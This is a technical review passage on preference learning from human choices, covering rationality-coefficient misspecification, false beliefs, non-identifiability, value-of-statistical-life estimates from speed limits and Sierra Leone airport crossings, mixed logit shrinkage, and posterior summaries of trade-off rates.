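*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) shows that uncertainty about threats makes a person's preferences easier to infer. The paper considers an observer who watches someone make yes-or-no decisions and tries to infer how that person weighs one kind of mistake against the other. For example, an emergency room doctor must decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. A doctor who makes the best use of the evidence treats whenever the probability of a heart attack is at least *c*, where *c* is the weight the doctor gives to treating someone who isn't having one and 1 − *c* is the weight given to failing to treat someone who is.

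The search task has the same form. With equal penalties for injury and delay, *c* is (1 − *w*) / *w*, or 1 divided by the trade-off rate. A soldier with a weight of 0.7 has a *c* of 0.43 and waits whenever the drone reports a value above 0.43. Laidlaw and Russell assume that *c* is below 1, which in the search task means a weight above 0.5, the same limit as before.

The observer finds *c* by looking for the probability at which the decisions switch, so the useful cases are those close to the switch. Laidlaw and Russell prove that the observer can find *c* to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, from

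ln(2/δ) / (*d*ε)

decisions, where *d* is roughly the density of cases around the threshold. If the drone's reports are spread evenly from 0 to 1, then *d* is 1, and 74 buildings are enough to find *c* to within 0.05 with 95% probability. For the soldier at 0.7, that fixes the weight to within about 0.025. If reports near the threshold are only a tenth as common, the number rises to about 740. The paper also proves that no other method can improve on this formula by more than a constant factor.

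If every case is clear, *d* is zero and no amount of data is enough to determine a person's weights. Nobody would quarantine a traveller who has a perfectly accurate negative test, so releasing that traveller reveals nothing about how the decision-maker weighs public health against freedom of movement. The same problem would arise if a drone could always detect with certainty whether a building was empty. Every soldier would enter the empty buildings, and their choices at the others would show only whether their weights were above 0.5.

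These results apply to people who make no random errors, but Laidlaw and Russell also allow for systematic ones. A hurried doctor might look only at blood pressure and heart rate. If the observer knows this, the same formula applies, with the probability of a heart attack recalculated from those two readings. An observer who doesn't know which evidence the doctor uses can still identify the doctor's preferences under an extra technical condition, but the number of decisions needed can grow with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

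Laidlaw and Russell show that an observer who assumes only that a person's decisions are nearly as good as the best possible ones can't identify the person's preferences, even with unlimited data. Jeon and colleagues' argument for the logistic rule starts from a similar assumption about how far the person's reward falls short of the best possible. To learn how the person weighs health against time, an observer has to assume something about the pattern of the mistakes as well as their size.

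Laidlaw and Russell also assume that people minimise their expected loss. They leave open what happens if people treat probabilities differently, as prospect theory and other behavioural models propose.

### Misjudging the rationality coefficient

Many studies set κ to 1. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types*, tested how much harm this does. They simulated people with various values of κ in gridworlds, and compared an observer who assumed κ = 1 with one who first estimated κ from choices made under known reward functions. When the simulated people were very erratic, the observer who estimated κ learned the rewards much better, and did about as well as one who knew the true κ.

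Overestimating κ did more harm than underestimating it, because an observer who thinks a person is careful treats every slip as strong evidence about that person's weight. Suppose a soldier with a weight of 0.7 enters by mistake at *p* = 0.7. An observer who initially considers the weights 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 equally likely gives the true weight a probability of 20%. After the slip, this falls to 14% if the observer assumes κ = 0.2, to 4% if κ = 1, and to about 1 in 40,000 if κ = 5.

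Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise erring on the low side when κ is uncertain. They support this with a proof that if a person never makes mistakes, the true reward function fits the choices best whatever κ the observer assumes. But the proof leaves out the sum over the available options in the logistic rule, and the result doesn't hold in the search task. For example, if an error-free soldier with a weight of 0.7 waits at *p* = 0.7, the best-fitting weight is 1 for any finite κ above zero.

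Guessing κ too low can also bias the estimate. The soldier with *w* = 0.7 and κ = 1 waits at about 35 of 40 buildings with *p* = 0.7. From these choices, an observer who assumes κ = 0.5 estimates *w* at 0.81, with a standard deviation of 0.055. One who assumes κ = 2 estimates it at 0.64, with a standard deviation of 0.014. The first estimate is further from the true weight, but it is off by only about two of its standard deviations, compared with four for the second. So the low guess is safer mainly because it leaves the observer less confident.

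Fitting κ to a person's choices can partly make up for mistakes that aren't random. In the simulations, it helped with people who gave too little thought to later rewards and people who paid too much attention to extreme moments. It didn't help with optimists, who planned as if good outcomes were more likely than they were. In a study with seven people, the fitted κ also gave better results than the default when the task was hard because they had to control a character with slippery movement. When they only had to compare two paths, they made few mistakes and the choice of κ made little difference.

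A person who picks each option about half the time may be indifferent, or may find the options hard to judge. Xing therefore warns in *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) against reading a weak preference as indifference. In that paper's case study of perceptual comparisons, response times and gaze gave information about the gap between options that the choices did not. An advising agent could perhaps time the soldier's decisions, although a slow decision may only mean the soldier is tired.

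### False beliefs about danger

The optimists in that simulation had false beliefs, which are harder to deal with than carelessness. With κ = 1, a soldier who has a health weight of 0.60 and thinks the chance of a threat is 0.9 when the drone reports 0.7 waits 80% of the time. A soldier with the same weight who accepted the drone's figure would wait only 55% of the time, and would need a weight of 0.67 to wait 80% of the time.

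More threat levels don't solve this problem. Suppose the soldier inflates every report by the same proportion, 9/7. Multiplying each *p* by a factor *m* changes the line from earlier to

log-odds = 10κ(*w* − 1) + 10κ*wm* × *p*

There are now three unknowns, but the line still has only a slope and an intercept, so the choices determine only the product of *m* and the trade-off rate. In this example, a person with accurate beliefs, a weight of 0.66 and a κ of 1.17 would choose with exactly the same probabilities at every building, as long as the inflated figure stays at or below 1. Changing the delay doesn't separate *m* from the trade-off rate. It would help if the soldier added the same amount to every report, because that error affects the log-odds differently from a change in the delay.

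The simplest remedy is to ask people how dangerous they think a building is. The observer can also try to correct their beliefs before learning from their choices, but people may not accept the correction.

Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, ran a randomised trial to test whether beliefs affect people's feedback. The 211 participants, mostly students, helped plan routes for an elf who had to cross a grid of tiles to reach a cookie without falling into holes. The grid looked either grassy or icy. The experimenters then told each participant, at random, either that the ground was stable or that it was slippery and sloped towards the holes. The goal stayed the same throughout, and participants never saw the elf follow a plan, so they couldn't check what they had been told.

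Participants rated how likely Elfie was to slip on a path next to the holes, then gave three kinds of feedback. They chose between two routes, dragged points on a planned route to correct it, and placed obstacles to stop Elfie and force a new plan. The experimenters measured whether each participant's feedback was closer to the best routes for slippery ground or for stable ground.

The instructions changed the feedback by about one standard deviation in total. On the grassy map, a little over half of this effect (0.59 standard deviations, 95% interval 0.29 to 0.92) went through the participants' ratings of the danger. On the icy map, the part that went through these ratings was 0.33 standard deviations (95% interval 0.15 to 0.55). The three kinds of feedback did not differ significantly in the trial, so switching from one to another probably wouldn't remove the problem.

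The instructions were assigned at random, so the evidence that they changed the feedback is strong. The split between direct and indirect effects is less certain, since nobody can assign beliefs at random, and some participants may have given the feedback they thought the wording called for. The instructions were also blunter than most real misunderstandings. Shaheen and colleagues didn't run a reward-learning program on the data, so we can't tell from the trial how wrong the learned rewards would have been. The trial does show that an observer who assumes people's beliefs are accurate is using feedback that partly reflects something else.

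### Inferring beliefs and inconsistencies together

An observer can treat a person's beliefs as another unknown. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) did this for simulated people looking for somewhere to eat. It put a prior on how much the person valued each restaurant, their beliefs about which were open, how noisy their choices were, and how strongly they discounted the future, then used Bayes' rule to infer all of these together.

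The discounting model divides a reward *d* steps away by 1 + *kd*, where *k* sets the strength of the discounting. This can make a person's preferences inconsistent over time. Someone might prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but when the thirtieth day comes, take the $100 rather than wait one more day for the $110.

In one example, Alice sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop, and gives in. Beth has similar preferences but expects to be tempted, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. An observer who allowed only for random errors would find Alice's route puzzling, because it isn't the best way to either place. Beth's detour would also make sense if she had been heading for a noodle shop that she didn't know was closed.

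Evans and colleagues also tested their program on three outings by one person, who ended up at the doughnut shop twice and once at the café by Beth's longer route. They estimated a 59% probability that the person preferred the café. Using a model without temptation, they inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the café visit as noise.

The paper compared these inferences with human judgements. In the test with three outings, 54% of 50 people thought that the person preferred the café. That is close to the program's 59%, but with a margin of error of 7 points it is also close to an even split. People's written explanations for Alice's and Beth's routes gave better support, since most mentioned preferences, false beliefs or temptation, all of which the program could represent. But agreement with human observers doesn't prove that an inference is right, because the diners are fictional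 and have no known preferences to compare it with.

Temptation could also explain why the soldier calls off the armoured robot halfway through the delay. The soldier may care about health but have given in to impatience, rather than having a low health weight.

### Preference or mistake

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that no amount of observed behaviour is enough to distinguish what a person wants from the mistakes they make in pursuing it. They model a person as a reward function and a planner, which is the process that turns the reward function into behaviour. Many different pairs of reward function and planner produce the same behaviour.

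At least three explanations fit a soldier who waits whenever *p* is above 0.43. The first is that the soldier has a health weight of 0.7 and a planner that always picks the better action. The second is that the soldier likes injuries and delays, in the same proportions as a soldier of the first kind dislikes them, and always picks the worse action. In the logistic rule, this reverses the signs of both the rewards and κ, which leaves every probability unchanged. The third is that the soldier wants nothing and just follows the rule "wait above 0.43". All three predict the same choices at every building, whatever the costs, as long as the rule in the third covers those costs too.

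Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because the strange explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be. Describing the reversed soldier takes only two more minus signs than describing the sensible one, and the account of the soldier who wants nothing is only a description of the behaviour. A realistic account of a person, with particular biases and values, is probably more complicated than either, so a preference for simplicity could count against the true explanation.

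But observers can also make explicit assumptions about people. If we assume that κ is positive and that nobody enjoys being injured, we can rule out the reversed soldier. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this reply, and they call such assumptions normative because they can't be deduced from behaviour.

Another possible assumption is that people usually mean it when they express regret. If a soldier often enters without waiting and later says this was foolish, the entries may be mistakes rather than signs that the soldier puts little weight on health. This evidence should be interpreted carefully, since people also express regret out of politeness or because a reasonable gamble turned out badly.

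In the search task, the argument casts more doubt on the size of the weights than on their sign, because hardly anyone would claim that the soldier wants to be hurt. A soldier who waits at *p* = 0.2 may value health very highly, or may have an anxious habit they would rather lose. Evans and colleagues give a similar example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A program could predict this person's smoking very well and still be wrong about what they value. To decide such cases, the observer needs a view about which influences on a choice count as part of the person's preferences.

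### How joint inference widens the posterior

An observer who is unsure about κ or about a person's beliefs should include that uncertainty in the posterior for the weight. Abels and colleagues do this for three language models playing games in which their own payoff may conflict with their partner's payoff or with the environment. Their method infers the weights on these outcomes along with five features of imperfect decision-making: how closely choices follow the calculated values, how strongly the player discounts the future, how often it looks only one step ahead, whether it tends to repeat its last action, and how often it picks at random. A player that contributes little to a shared fund may put little weight on its partner's payoff, or it may not have planned for later rounds. The posterior for the weights averages over the possible values of the five features.

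Uncertainty about κ also weakens the inference in the search task. The earlier soldier waited against advice at *p* = 0.7. With the same five candidate weights and κ known to be 1, the posterior mean is 0.78 and the standard deviation is 0.13. If κ is equally likely to be 0.1 or 1, the mean drops to 0.67 and the standard deviation rises to 0.24, close to the prior's 0.28. Waiting is then weaker evidence of caution, because a careless soldier might have chosen it at random.

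More data can remove most of this extra uncertainty if the data are varied. For each game, Abels and colleagues used 500 different scenarios and repeated 100 of them ten times. The different scenarios showed how the players traded one outcome against another, and the repeated ones showed how consistent they were. The fitted model predicted new choices better than versions that assumed nearly perfect decisions.

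Good predictions don't guarantee that the weights are right, and Abels and colleagues say that estimating preferences and decision-making jointly doesn't establish a unique way to separate them. Unusually, they could check the weights, because they had told the players what to value. Across all the instructions, the estimated weights correlated closely with the intended ones, at between 0.87 and 0.92 in the three games. But when players were told to care only about the environment, which should give an environmental weight of 1, the average estimates were 0.99, 0.88 and 0.42. The estimates alone can't show whether the players followed the instructions less faithfully in the last game or the model misread their choices.

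A narrow posterior doesn't show that the inferred weight is right either, because its width is calculated on the assumption that the choice model is correct. Suppose an observer assumes that the soldier with a weight of 0.60 who inflates every danger by 9/7 has accurate beliefs, but infers κ along with the weight. After 1,000 unadvised choices, half at *p* = 0.3 and half at *p* = 0.7, the posterior for the weight would be centred on about 0.66 with a standard deviation of 0.005, which puts the true weight more than ten standard deviations away. The fit would still look excellent, and the observer would predict the soldier's next choices at such buildings very well.

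If the observer instead allowed for about 20% uncertainty in how the soldier scales the danger, the standard deviation would be about 0.045. The true weight would then be well within the plausible range, but further choices of the same kind would hardly narrow that range.

The error also affects the agent's advice. With the inferred weight of 0.66, waiting is better whenever *p* is above 0.52, but with this soldier's real weight, the threshold is 0.67. At a building with an accurate report of 0.6, the agent would recommend waiting and the soldier would probably accept, even though entering would be better given the soldier's real weight and the correct danger.

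## What travellers' choices show about safety and time

A student playing a soldier in a video game risks only health points, but economists have estimated the same kind of trade-off from choices in which people could die. They usually express it as the value of a statistical life, which is the total a group would pay to prevent one expected death among its members. If 100,000 people would each pay $10 to lower their own risk of death by 1 in 100,000, the value is $1 million. Dividing the value of a statistical life by the value of an hour gives the trade-off between life and time, in hours per death.

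### Speed limits in the United States

In 1974, the US Congress set a national speed limit of 55 miles per hour to save fuel. In 1987 it let states raise the limit to 65 on rural interstate highways, and 40 of them did. *Using Mandated Speed Limits to Measure the Value of a Statistical Life* (Ashenfelter and Greenstone, 2004) treats the states' decision as a choice between travel time and lives.

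Ashenfelter and Greenstone estimate that the higher limit raised speeds by about 4%, or 2.5 miles per hour, and fatality rates by about 35%. In their 2002 working paper of the same title, they estimate that drivers saved about 125,000 hours for each additional death in the 21 states that raised the limit and had complete data. At the average hourly wage, that time was worth $1.54 million in 1997 dollars, with a sampling error of perhaps a third.

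Raising the speed limit shows that a state valued the hours saved more than the lives lost, so its trade-off rate was at most 125,000 hours per death. For a single driver, this means accepting at most 75 minutes of delay to lower the risk of death by 1 in 100,000. The true rate could be much lower. Refusing the higher speed limit is evidence that a state valued the lives more than the hours. Ashenfelter and Greenstone's second model uses the differences in adoption between states to estimate the value of a life itself, rather than only an upper limit. Its estimates were mostly below $1.54 million but very imprecise.

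The number of deaths caused by speed is hard to measure because drivers slow down on dangerous roads, which leaves speeds and deaths almost unrelated in ordinary records. A companion paper, *Estimating the Value of a Statistical Life* (Ashenfelter and Greenstone, 2004), addresses this by using the change in the law as an instrumental variable, meaning something that changes speeds and affects deaths only through speed. The paper compares rural interstates with other roads where the limit stayed at 55, and with roads in seven states that kept the old limit. A 10% rise in deaths went with a fall of about 1% in travel time, which gives $1.44 million or $1.64 million per death, depending on which roads are included. The method would fail if, for example, states had changed their policing of the same roads at the same time.

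Inferring people's preferences from the law requires two further assumptions. The first is that legislators knew the risks, which is plausible because a widely circulated National Research Council report had summarised the evidence in 1984. The second is that each state's decision reflected a driver and voter near the middle of the range of preferences. Ashenfelter and Greenstone support this by pointing out that no state reversed its decision, but that is fairly weak evidence, since laws often survive without matching what most people want. Even if the assumption holds, we can learn little from the choice about cautious drivers, who have to share the road with faster traffic whatever they prefer.

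The dollar figure also depends on valuing time at the average wage. If an hour in a car is worth half that wage, the upper limit falls to $0.77 million, although the 125,000 hours stay the same. The calculation also leaves out non-fatal injuries and extra fuel, and counting them would lower the limit further.

Quiggin (2004), in *More research on speeding and road deaths*, noted that this value is lower than most estimates of the value people place on risks to life, such as those based on extra pay for dangerous jobs. Part of the difference may come from publication bias. Ashenfelter and Greenstone calculated a separate value for each of the 21 states, as if each were its own study, and the weighted average was $1.14 million. Only three states had statistically significant results, and these averaged $2.31 million, so publishing only the significant results would have roughly doubled the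 apparent value.

### Crossing to the airport in Sierra Leone

An estuary separates Sierra Leone's international airport from the capital, Freetown. In *Risky Transportation Choices and the Value of a Statistical Life*, León and Miguel (2016) studied travellers' choices among four ways of crossing the estuary. In August and September 2012, interviewers at the landings asked 561 travellers about their current trip and up to four earlier ones, which gave data on 1,793 trips.

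| | Ticket | Travel time | Deaths per 100,000 passenger trips | Share of trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferry | up to $2 | 100 minutes | 4.43 | 57% |
| Water taxi | $35–40 | 35 minutes | 2.55 | 25% |
| Hovercraft | $35–50 | 28 minutes | 3.88 | 16% |
| Helicopter | $70–80 | 12 minutes | 18.41 | 2% |

The choice model is the logistic rule again, with an expected reward that depends on the risk of death and the total cost. The total cost is the ticket price plus the travel time valued at the traveller's hourly wage. León and Miguel therefore assume the value of time and estimate how people trade risk against money.

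For a traveller whose time is worth $20 an hour, the ferry costs about $35 in total and the water taxi about $52. The water taxi lowers the risk of death by 1.88 in 100,000, so an error-free traveller who takes the ferry must value a statistical life at less than about $870,000. If the traveller's time is actually worth $10 an hour, the cost difference is larger and the limit rises to about $1.45 million. Above $35 an hour, the water taxi is both safer and cheaper overall, so under the model, a ferry trip can only be an error or reflect a preference for something else about the ferry.

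León and Miguel estimated an average value of $577,000 for African travellers (95% interval $398,000 to $1.14 million) and $924,000 for the others, who came mainly from wealthy countries (95% interval $685,000 to $1.26 million). These estimates adjust for travellers' opinions of each option's comfort, noise, crowding, location and clientele. Without that adjustment, the estimates were $295,000 for African travellers and $1.01 million for the others. Factors that the survey didn't ask about could shift the estimates in a similar way.

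The difference between the groups nearly disappears when we convert the values to time. Dividing each one by the group's average wage gives about 20,000 hours per death for Africans and 19,000 for the others. A traveller with a rate of 20,000 would accept 12 minutes of delay to lower the risk of death by 1 in 100,000. The two groups may therefore differ more in what money is worth to them than in how they weigh life against time. But this conversion relies on the assumed value of time, the intervals are wide, and averages of trade-off rates need care in any case. (As a health weight, with losses measured in deaths and hours, 20,000 would be 0.99995.)

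### Did the travellers know the risks?

León and Miguel assume that travellers knew the recorded death rates. Travellers were mostly right about the helicopter, which 63% ranked as the most dangerous option. But 60% thought the ferry was the safest, although its death rate was the second highest, and 84% of ferry passengers gave safety as a reason for taking it. The model treats their choice as accepting extra danger to save money. Many of them probably believed they were spending extra time to be safer. If so, the model understates how much they cared about safety.

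León and Miguel tested whether poor information affected the results by looking at people who should know more. The average value was $412,000 for Sierra Leoneans and $857,000 for other Africans, but the difference was not statistically significant. Leaving out first trips lowered the average for the whole sample from $598,000 to $491,000. These checks are somewhat reassuring, but they can't detect a mistake that experienced travellers share with newcomers.

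The recorded rates are also uncertain. The water taxi's rate comes from a single accident in which five people died. A second accident like it would have doubled the rate to 5.10, higher than the ferry's. Travellers who thought the ferry was safer may therefore have been reasonable, even though the accident record showed the opposite.

Travellers in this setting chose more freely than the workers in studies of dangerous jobs. Those studies may mostly include workers who don't mind danger, whereas everyone who flew to or from Sierra Leone had to cross the estuary somehow, though some foreigners may have stayed away. People who couldn't afford $40 weren't very free to choose anything but a cheap ferry. About 40% of travellers had somebody else pay for part of the trip, but those who paid for themselves had a similar average value, $521,000.

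León and Miguel then applied the African average to a proposed new airport that would make the crossing unnecessary. They estimated that the airport would save 9.45 lives a year, worth $5.5 million annually, or about $60 million in total after discounting. It was expected to cost $312 million. Using the average this way assumes that the travellers' preferences should guide the decision, but the travellers were far richer than most Sierra Leoneans, many of whom might prefer to spend the money on something else.

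### How people differ, and how much we know about one of them

Averages like these are of limited use to an agent advising one person. The agent needs to distinguish the population distribution, which describes how health weights vary from person to person, from the individual posterior, which describes how uncertain an observer is about one person's weight. Watching the same soldier for longer narrows the posterior for that soldier but doesn't change how much weights vary among soldiers.

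The speed-limit estimates show how easy it is to confuse the two. The values for individual states ranged from −$1.12 million in Arkansas to $9.71 million in Wisconsin, which looks like a huge difference in preferences. But Ashenfelter and Greenstone couldn't reject the hypothesis that the underlying relationship was the same everywhere, and found that sampling error alone could explain the whole range. (This doesn't prove that the states agree, because estimates this imprecise could hide real differences.)

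Economists often use a mixed logit model to estimate the population distribution. An ordinary logit model applies the logistic rule with the same weights for everyone. In a mixed logit model, each person has their own weights, drawn from a population distribution, and keeps them from one choice to the next. For the health weight, the probability of a person's whole series of choices is

P(choices) = ∫ P(choices | *w*) *g*(*w*) d*w*

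where *g*(*w*) is the population distribution. The integral is an average over all the weights the person might have, with common weights counting for more. The researcher looks for the distribution that makes everybody's choices most probable.

Seeing each person choose more than once helps greatly to show how people differ. Suppose half of all soldiers have a health weight of 0.5 and half have 0.9. At *p* = 0.7 with κ = 1 and no advice, 59% will wait. If every soldier had a weight of 0.61, 59% would also wait, so one choice per soldier at this threat level can't distinguish the two populations. With two choices each, 51% of the mixed population would wait both times, compared with 35% of the uniform one.

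León and Miguel had about three trips per traveller, which wasn't enough to estimate the shape of each coefficient's distribution freely. They assumed a triangular distribution that starts at zero, so a single number sets both its mean and its width, and the standard deviation is always 41% of the mean. The averages therefore come from the data, but the variation among travellers is largely an assumption.

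### From the population to one person

Revelt and Train (1999), in *Customer-Specific Taste Parameters and Mixed Logit*, show how to use Bayes' rule to infer where an individual's tastes lie in the population distribution, which serves as the prior. Train's textbook chapter *Individual-Level Parameters* (2012) covers the same subject.

Two soldiers who make the same choices in the same situations get the same posterior. A soldier who has made no choices yet counts as a random member of the population.

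Revelt and Train first tried the method on simulated customers whose tastes were known. Each taste had a standard deviation of 1 across customers. Guessing the population mean for every customer gave an average error of 0.8. Using each customer's posterior mean instead gave an average error of 0.72 after one choice. The error fell to about 0.45 after 10 choices, 0.35 after 20 and 0.25 after 50, with most of the improvement coming early.

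They then used a survey of 361 residential electricity customers, who each chose among four hypothetical suppliers in 8 to 12 situations. (*Exercise 3* (Train and Croissant, 2026) still uses the data to teach mixed logit.) The average customer wanted a shorter contract, but one of the three customers Revelt and Train describe in detail was willing to pay more for a longer one, so a supplier that knew only the average would have made this customer the wrong offer.

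Revelt and Train set aside each customer's last choice to test the model. Using only the population distribution, the model gave the option the customer chose an average probability of 0.35. With the individual posteriors, this rose to 0.50. The prediction improved for 260 customers and got worse for the other 101, perhaps because their last choice involved a trade-off that their earlier choices hadn't included. The choices were hypothetical, so the test shows that people answer a survey consistently, but not that they would buy electricity the same way.

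### Why individual means are too similar

A posterior mean lies between what a person's own choices suggest and the population mean. This pull towards the population mean is called shrinkage. If both distributions are bell curves, its size has a simple formula:

posterior mean = population mean + *s* × (individual estimate − population mean)

*s* = population variance / (population variance + error variance)

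The individual estimate uses only that person's choices, and the error variance measures how far such estimates typically miss.

Suppose health weights have a population mean of 0.6 and a variance of 0.04, and the error variance is also 0.04. Then *s* is one half, so each posterior mean is halfway between the weight a person's choices suggest and the population mean. A soldier whose choices suggest 0.8 gets a posterior mean of 0.7, and one whose choices suggest 0.4 gets 0.5.

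This is sensible for each soldier, because an extreme estimate is partly luck. But a list of the posterior means gives the wrong picture of the group. The individual estimates have a variance of 0.08, since they contain both real differences and errors. Halving every distance from the mean divides the variance by four, which leaves 0.02. If we ignore the limits at 0 and 1, the consequences are as follows:

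| | Variance | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| True weights | 0.04 | 16% |
| Individual estimates | 0.08 | 24% |
| Posterior means | 0.02 | 8% |

If a planner counts the soldiers whose posterior mean is above 0.8, the count will be half the number whose weight is actually above 0.8. Counting the individual estimates above 0.8 gives too high a number. The posterior means vary too little because they leave out the variance of 0.02 that each soldier's posterior has around its mean. Averaging the full posteriors of all the soldiers includes that variance and reproduces the population distribution if the model is correct. Revelt and Train use this as a check on their model.

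Their electricity data show the same effect. For contract length, the standard deviation of tastes was 0.379 in the population and 0.318 among the individual means. The means therefore captured about 70% of the variance, which is a fairly good result from around ten choices per person.

With only about three trips per traveller, shrinkage was probably much stronger in Sierra Leone. When León and Miguel modelled Africans and non-Africans separately, the African average was 38% lower. When they fitted one population distribution to everyone and used it to calculate a value for each traveller, the African average was only about 5% lower. The single distribution pulls both groups' values towards the same mean, so the smaller gap is poor evidence that the groups are alike.

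Shrinkage may also help explain a puzzling result about income. León and Miguel found that a traveller who earned 1% more had an individual value only 0.03% to 0.04% higher. But in an earlier version, *Transportation Choices and the Value of Statistical Life* (León and Miguel, 2013), the increase was 1.77%, even though the averages for the two groups were the same. The average values seem much more reliable than the conclusions about who values safety most.

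### Using other people's choices as a prior

The population distribution is also useful before an observer has met a person. *Utilities as Random Variables* (Chajewska and Koller, 2000) was an early application of this idea in medicine. A patient's utility for an outcome is a number for how good or bad it would be for that patient. Doctors can find it by asking questions, but complete interviews take a long time. Chajewska and Koller treated the utility as an unknown quantity and learned its probability distribution from a database of patients who had answered some of the questions. They also looked for structure in the utilities, so that an answer about one outcome could help estimate others. On simulated data and a real prenatal diagnosis database, this gave robust estimates from far fewer questions.

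In the search task, Bhat and colleagues' prior from earlier participants serves the same purpose. Suppose earlier soldiers were mostly cautious, and the observer gives the weights 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 prior probabilities of 5%, 10%, 20%, 35% and 30%. The prior mean is 0.65. A new soldier then enters at *p* = 0.7 against advice, and the mean falls to 0.42. With equal prior probabilities, it would have fallen to 0.31.

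If the new soldier resembles the earlier ones, 0.42 is the better estimate, because the entry may well have been a mistake. But a soldier who really is in a hurry will get overly cautious advice for longer. Further choices will correct this, but the task barely distinguishes between weights below 0.5, so within that range the estimate will still depend on what other people were like.

The earlier people also need to come from the same population as the person being observed. A prior built from Sierra Leone's airport travellers, most of whom had university degrees, could be badly wrong for a fisherman crossing the same water. If the database records facts such as income, the observer can make the population distribution depend on them, but people with the same income still differ in how they weigh safety against time.

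## Mean, median and mode of the posterior

The mean, median and mode of a lopsided posterior can differ a lot, especially after the weight is converted to a trade-off rate.

### The error each one minimises

Each summary is the best estimate under a different measure of error. If the error is the squared distance from the true weight, the best estimate is the mean. Let *m* be the posterior mean, *a* any estimate, and E the average over the posterior. Then

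E[(*w* − *a*)²] = E[(*w* − *m*)²] + 2(*m* − *a*)E[*w* − *m*] + (*m* − *a*)²

= E[(*w* − *m*)²] + (*m* − *a*)²

The middle term disappears because *w* − *m* averages to zero. The first remaining term is the posterior variance, which doesn't depend on the estimate, and the second is zero only when *a* = *m*.

If the error is the distance between the estimate and the true weight, the best estimate is the median. Raising an estimate slightly moves it closer to every weight above it and farther, by the same amount, from every weight below it. Raising an estimate that starts below the median therefore reduces the average error until half of the probability lies on each side.

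The choice of error measure can decide which estimate looks best. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) simulated a volatile asset price and scored several forecasters over 100,000 days. One gave the true mean every day, and another always said 0.05. The second had a slightly lower average absolute error (0.96 against 0.97) because the median price was far below the mean. A forecaster who reported the median had an error of 0.86. Gneiting concludes that anyone who requests a single number should first specify either the error measure or the summary they want, such as the mean or median.

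The mode is the point where the posterior density is highest. Textbooks often justify it with an all-or-nothing error, which is 0 if the estimate falls within some small distance of the truth and 1 otherwise. They argue that the best estimate approaches the mode as that distance shrinks. Bassett and Deride (2016) show in *Maximum a Posteriori Estimators as a Limit of Bayes Estimators* that this can fail. Their counterexample has one sharp peak and infinitely many plateaus, each narrower and slightly higher than the last but all lower than the peak. As the distance shrinks, the best estimate moves along the plateaus and never approaches the peak. This can't happen with a continuous density on the interval from 0 to 1, so the usual justification works for most posteriors over the health weight. But the all-or-nothing error is an odd thing to minimize, since missing by 0.05 is as bad as missing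 by 0.5.

A drawback of using the median with three or more weights is that the medians of several proportions need not sum to 1, whereas their means always do (*Minimax Estimation of Discrete Distributions under ℓ₁ Loss*, 2014). If every combination of three weights is equally likely, each weight has a mean of 0.33 and a median of 0.29, and the three medians sum to 0.88.

### One posterior, several trade-off rates

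Suppose the posterior for a soldier's health weight is Beta(8, 2), with density 72*w*⁷(1 − *w*). The logistic rule doesn't produce exactly this shape, but a Beta distribution makes the arithmetic easy. The soldier is probably cautious, but the posterior has a long tail of lower weights. We can convert each summary of the weight to a trade-off rate, *w* / (1 − *w*), or work out the distribution of the rate and then summarise that.

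| Summary | Health weight | Converted to a rate | Taken from the rate's own distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.80 | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| Median | 0.82 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Mode | 0.875 | 7.0 | 2.3 |

The two means differ because the rate rises steeply as the weight approaches 1, reaching 19 at a weight of 0.95 and 99 at 0.99. Weights above 0.95 have 7% of the probability but contribute 37% of the mean rate. The soldier's rate has only a 26% chance of being above its mean of 8.

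We get a different average if we use the inverse rate, which is the number of units of health loss that offset one unit of time loss. The mean of the inverse rate is 2/7, and inverting that gives a rate of 3.5. So the same posterior gives the soldier an average rate of 8 if we average in units of delay and 3.5 if we average in units of health.

The median avoids this problem. A higher weight always means a higher rate, so the median weight converts to the median rate.

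The mode depends on the scale because a density measures probability per unit of the scale. The weights from 0.90 to 0.95 cover a twentieth of the weight scale, but the corresponding rates run from 9 to 19. The same probability is spread over a much wider interval, so the density there is lower and the peak shifts to smaller rates. The "most probable" trade-off rate is therefore 7 on the weight scale, 2.3 on the rate scale, and 4 (a weight of 0.80) on the scale of the logarithm of the rate.

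A credible interval is a range that contains the weight with a stated posterior probability. The usual 95% interval leaves 2.5% of the probability on each side. For Beta(8, 2), it runs from 0.52 to 0.97. Its ends, like the median, convert directly to rates, so the interval for the rate runs from 1.1 to about 35. Some researchers prefer the shortest interval that contains 95% of the probability, which here runs from 0.57 to 0.99. But the shortest interval, like the mode, depends on the scale. Converting its ends gives rates of 1.3 and about 115, whereas the shortest interval for the rate itself runs from about 0.4 to 23.

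### When the mean rate is infinite

If the posterior is uniform from 0 to 1, the mean weight is 0.5 and the median rate is 1, but the mean rate is infinite. Weights up to *c* contribute

−*c* − ln(1 − *c*)

to the mean rate. This is 3.6 when *c* is 0.99 and 8.2 when it is 0.9999, and it keeps growing without limit as *c* approaches 1.

More data don't necessarily make the mean rate finite. Under the logistic rule, a person with a weight of exactly 1 has some chance, however small, of making any given series of choices. An observer who starts from a uniform prior will therefore always have some posterior density at 1, which is enough to make the mean rate infinite, even for a soldier who has entered a hundred buildings without waiting once.

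An observer who lists candidate weights may not notice that the mean rate depends on the number of candidates, because each answer looks reasonable on its own. With the five weights from 0.1 to 0.9, all equally likely, the mean rate is 2.6. With 1,000 evenly spaced weights it is 7.9, and with a million it is 14.8.

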